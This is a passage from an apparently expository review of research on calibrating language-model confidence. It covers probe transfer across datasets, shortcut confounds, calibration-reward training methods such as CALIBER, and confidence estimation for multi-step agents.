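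Yang and colleagues trained each linear probe on one dataset and tested it on all seven. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B. SimpleQA contains obscure factual questions, and AIME contains difficult competition problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model's accuracy, old → new | Brier score | Brier score if trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA | 60% → 3% | 0.059 | 0.031 |
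| SimpleQA | TriviaQA | 3% → 60% | 0.426 | 0.116 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 94% → 83% | 0.068 | 0.047 |
| MATH | AIME | 83% → 21% | 0.077 | 0.058 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 60% → 94% | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GSM8K | SimpleQA | 94% → 3% | 0.518 | 0.031 |
| MATH | SimpleQA | 83% → 3% | 0.857 | 0.031 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, such as factual knowledge or mathematics, but not consistently between domains. The results in the table broadly support this, with one large exception. For all three models tested, probes trained on SimpleQA did worse on TriviaQA than random numbers between 0 and 1. Their training data contained almost no right answers, so they had little chance to learn to recognize questions the model can answer.

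#### How much the base rate explains

Because the table includes the model's accuracy, one can compare each probe with a predictor that always outputs the model's accuracy on the old dataset. For Qwen3-8B, a constant estimate of 60% would have a Brier score of at least 0.33 on SimpleQA. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.059, so it must have predicted a much lower chance of success on most of these questions. The MATH probe did the same on AIME, scoring 0.077 where a constant 83% would have scored at least 0.38. A probe can therefore stay calibrated through a large change in the base rate if its features also reflect the change.

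When tested on a different domain from the one they were trained on, some probes did no better than a constant prediction. For GPT-OSS-20B, always predicting the GSM8K accuracy of 96% would have given a Brier score between 0.84 and 0.88 on SimpleQA, and the probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.86. It had been trained on problems that the model nearly always solves, and it predicted almost as high a probability of success on questions about obscure facts, which the model nearly always gets wrong. The Qwen probe trained on MATH did worse on SimpleQA than a constant prediction of 83% would have, so its features were misleading there.

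These Brier scores don't show whether the probes still ranked the new questions correctly. If the GSM8K probe gave SimpleQA questions estimates between 0.90 and 0.99 in the right order, a few labels would fix most of the problem, but if the order was random, new labels could correct only the average estimate. Rank correlations after transfer would show which happened, but Yang and colleagues report only Brier scores for these tests.

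Both the Brier score and the rank correlation are reported for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, and the two can differ greatly. The Qwen probe trained and tested on SimpleQA had an excellent Brier score of 0.031, but its rank correlation with the true success rates was only 0.03. It had learned that Qwen almost always fails on SimpleQA, but almost nothing about which questions are exceptions.

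The good transfer from GSM8K to MATH is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models solve most problems in both. For Olmo-3-7B, the GSM8K probe had a Brier score of 0.050 on MATH. The model's stated confidence, rescaled with labeled MATH problems, had the same score even though it ranked the problems poorly, with a correlation of 0.16.

#### Mixed training data and stated confidence

Training one probe on both TriviaQA and GSM8K removed the worst failures. On SimpleQA, the Brier score for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.86 when the probe was trained on GSM8K alone to 0.07 when it was trained on both. The benefit was less reliable on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the mixed probe was better than either single-dataset probe for GPT-OSS-20B but worse than either for Qwen3-8B. Varied training data helps when it includes something similar to the new questions.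 The same condition applies to DEUP and to simulated shifts in images.

Asking the model to state its confidence needs no labeled data. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.058, compared with 0.253 for the probe trained on MATH and 0.097 for one trained on older AIME problems. But Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.409 on AIME, far worse than its MATH probe, so neither method is a safe default for an untested model.

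Changing the sampling temperature was a much milder shift. When Yang and colleagues lowered it from 0.6 to 0.15 for Olmo-3-7B, the probe's Brier score on TriviaQA rose only from 0.110 to 0.132.

#### A use that depends on calibration

These estimates can help to decide how many answers to sample for each problem. If the success rate is p and the system has already sampled k answers, one more answer raises the chance of having at least one right by

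p(1 − p)^k

For a problem with a success rate of 0.2, a third answer raises the chance of at least one correct answer by 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128. But if a probe trained on easier problems estimates the success rate at 0.95, the calculated gain is only 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.002. The system then gives the remaining attempts to other problems, so the hard problems that would benefit most from more attempts get the fewest. Ranking the problems correctly by difficulty wouldn't prevent this mistake if all the estimates were too high.

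### How much probes rely on topic and wording

A probe can seem to predict errors when it has only learned to recognize categories of question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests this with questions from three categories, which small models answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. If the categories were equally large, a predictor that used only a question's category would have an AUROC of 0.70, which many published probes do not exceed.

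The study compared probes on the models' activations with predictors based on the prompt, including its category. Over all questions, using the activations raised the accuracy of predicting right and wrong answers by 2.4 percentage points. Within single categories, accuracy rose by 3.0 points in one and fell by 2.5 points among obscure questions. These changes are smaller than the variation between test runs, so the category provided most of the information the probes could use.

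*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also explains why refusals should be easier to predict than errors. A model's activations determine whether it refuses, so they must contain the information needed to predict a refusal. Whether an answer is right also depends on the outside world, so the activations may not encode it. The very low scores of "I don't know" answers in *No Answer Needed* fit this explanation.

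*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes an even stronger shortcut. In one task, an answer counted as right or wrong depending on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. For a Qwen model, knowing the identifier alone was enough to predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. Adding activations to a predictor based on the model's output raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. A probe could do extremely well on this task by memorizing identifiers, but this would not help with identifiers it had never seen.

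On multiple-choice questions, where this shortcut was unavailable, the activations added more (0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama). So the activations contain some information that the output lacks, but the high score on the database task wasn't evidence of this.

A probe's signal also overlaps with the model's own confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how well probes on 14 models predicted output quality. Controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probes' signal. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, so a probe that is useful for one model may add very little for another.

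These controls suggest that when a probe trained on one dataset, such as trivia, is tested on new questions, researchers should also train predictors on the category, the text and the output probabilities, and test them on the same questions. *No Answer Needed* did part of this, so its results are more convincing than a high AUROC on a single dataset. The text-only predictor's collapse on arithmetic is the clearest case of a predictor failing because it relied on topic or wording.

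### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also reward a language model for stating its confidence accurately, instead of adding a probe. *Beyond Binary Rewards* does this with a squared-error reward, a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should state its confidence twice. Before it reasons, the model can estimate only how often it would solve the problem, so the reward compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After it answers, it can judge its particular solution, so the reward compares the second estimate with whether that answer was right.

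The models had 7 and 30 billion parameters and were trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The training checkpoint was chosen by its results on similar problems (BigMathDigits), then tested on other kinds of question without further adjustment. The results on the other datasets are therefore a fair test of transfer, but those on BigMathDigits may slightly overstate performance.

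The table gives the ECE and then the AUROC for the 30-billion-parameter model. "Accuracy only" means training that rewards right answers and ignores the stated confidence. "Before only" is CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method in which the model states its confidence once, before reasoning. The CALIBER figures are for the estimate made after the answer.

| Test questions | Accuracy only | Before only | RLCR | CALIBER |
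|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.162, 0.53 | 0.023, 0.51 | 0.029, 0.81 | 0.022, 0.80 |
| GPQA | 0.400, 0.50 | 0.190, 0.57 | 0.130, 0.62 | 0.025, 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.418, 0.51 | 0.183, 0.50 | 0.144, 0.81 | 0.111, 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 0.942, 0.51 | 0.756, 0.49 | 0.437, 0.67 | 0.399, 0.67 |

Rewarding calibration on mathematics also improved stated confidence on science and trivia questions. CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR on all four datasets, and its AUROC was about the same or higher. Some other methods that Finlay and colleagues tested were slightly better on single measures. For example, one had an ECE of 0.374 on SimpleQA, but its AUROC there was only 0.60.

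#### A constant that looked calibrated

The "before only" model had one of the lowest calibration errors on BigMathDigits, yet its AUROC was close to chance on every dataset. Its results are consistent with stating 80.5% confidence for every question. That constant would give an ECE of 0.023 on BigMathDigits, where the model solved 82.8% of the problems, and 0.756 on SimpleQA, where it answered 4.9% of the questions correctly. The GPQA and TriviaQA figures also match this constant.

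This is a pure case of a changed base rate. The confidence never distinguished easy questions from hard ones, but this didn't show on the familiar test set because the constant confidence happened to match the average accuracy there.

Finlay and colleagues describe how training can produce such a constant. All attempts at the same problem share one target for the estimate before reasoning, so the reward for that estimate hardly varies between attempts. The reward for a correct answer varies much more and dominates training. In CALIBER, they avoided this by first training only the estimate before reasoning, for 400 steps for the smaller model and 100 for the larger one.

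#### Different failures on different datasets

CALIBER's results for the larger model have more than one explanation. On TriviaQA, the ranking was better than on the mathematics problems used for training, but the calibration error was five times as high, as one would expect if the base rate had changed. A small number of labeled trivia questions could probably correct much of the error. On GPQA, the calibration error hardly rose but the ranking got worse, so the model's confidence was right on average but less useful for choosing which answers to check.

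On SimpleQA, both got worse. The model answered 5% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.40. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 45%. The corresponding figure after training on accuracy alone was 99%. CALIBER therefore removed more than half of the excess confidence, but the model's average stated confidence was still about nine times its accuracy.

The smaller model had a lower ECE on SimpleQA, at 0.296, but an AUROC of only 0.585 on GPQA. Its confidence moved slightly in the right direction from before reasoning to after answering. Across the three new datasets, it rose by an average of 5 points for right answers and fell by 3.6 points for wrong ones.

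#### Evidence for matching the targets

Finlay and colleagues tested whether the choice of targets mattered by swapping them, so that the reward compared the estimate before reasoning with a single outcome, and the estimate after answering with the success rate. For the smaller model, the swapped version was just as well calibrated on the familiar problems in BigMathDigits, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028 for the original. But it was worse calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.529 against 0.296, and also on GPQA and TriviaQA.

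The larger model showed the same pattern on the new datasets. But they describe the swapped version as having a first stage of 400 steps, compared with 100 for the larger CALIBER model, so the longer stage may explain some of the difference there. Their explanation is that an estimate made before reasoning must rely on features of the question, such as its subject and format, and that learning to use them helps the model detect unfamiliar questions. They haven't tested this directly.

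### Confidence for agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching the web, reading files and running programs. Small errors in calibration can become large ones over a long task. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 98% chance of success, the task succeeds 67% of the time. A predictor that estimates 99% for each step would put the task's chance of success at 82%.

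A predictor trained on whole tasks avoids multiplying these errors. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses a simple, interpretable model to predict the probability of success from features of an agent's entire run, such as how the agent's confidence changes from step to step. A version trained on several benchmarks had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, although its training included no GAIA tasks.

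This is encouraging because features such as a sudden loss of confidence may mean much the same thing in different tasks, while the subject of a question may not. But a constant confidence also achieved a low ECE on BigMathDigits, so how well the calibrator ranks runs on GAIA matters too. The estimate is available only after a run is complete. It can help a user decide whether to accept the result, but the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

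New tools can also change the base rate of correct answers without changing the questions. If a search engine lets an agent answer most SimpleQA questions, a probe trained on the same model without search will predict failures that no longer happen. The head trained by Kadavath and colleagues raised its estimate when a relevant document appeared in the prompt, so a predictor could in principle adjust for the improvement, but only if it runs again after each search.

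### Larger models

In *No Answer Needed*, the directions found in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, transferred well between more pairs of datasets than those found in the other models, and finding a good direction took fewer examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent their chance of success more consistently. However, one large model is weak evidence for a trend, and its directions predicted success on GSM8K no better than chance. They also warn that their results may not extend to proprietary or frontier models.

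Anyone with access to a closed model can ask how confident it is in its answers and compare that confidence with how often the answers are right. Training a probe requires the model's activations, which companies generally don't give to users, so outside researchers need the developer's help to test whether a probe on a closed model stays calibrated under shift.
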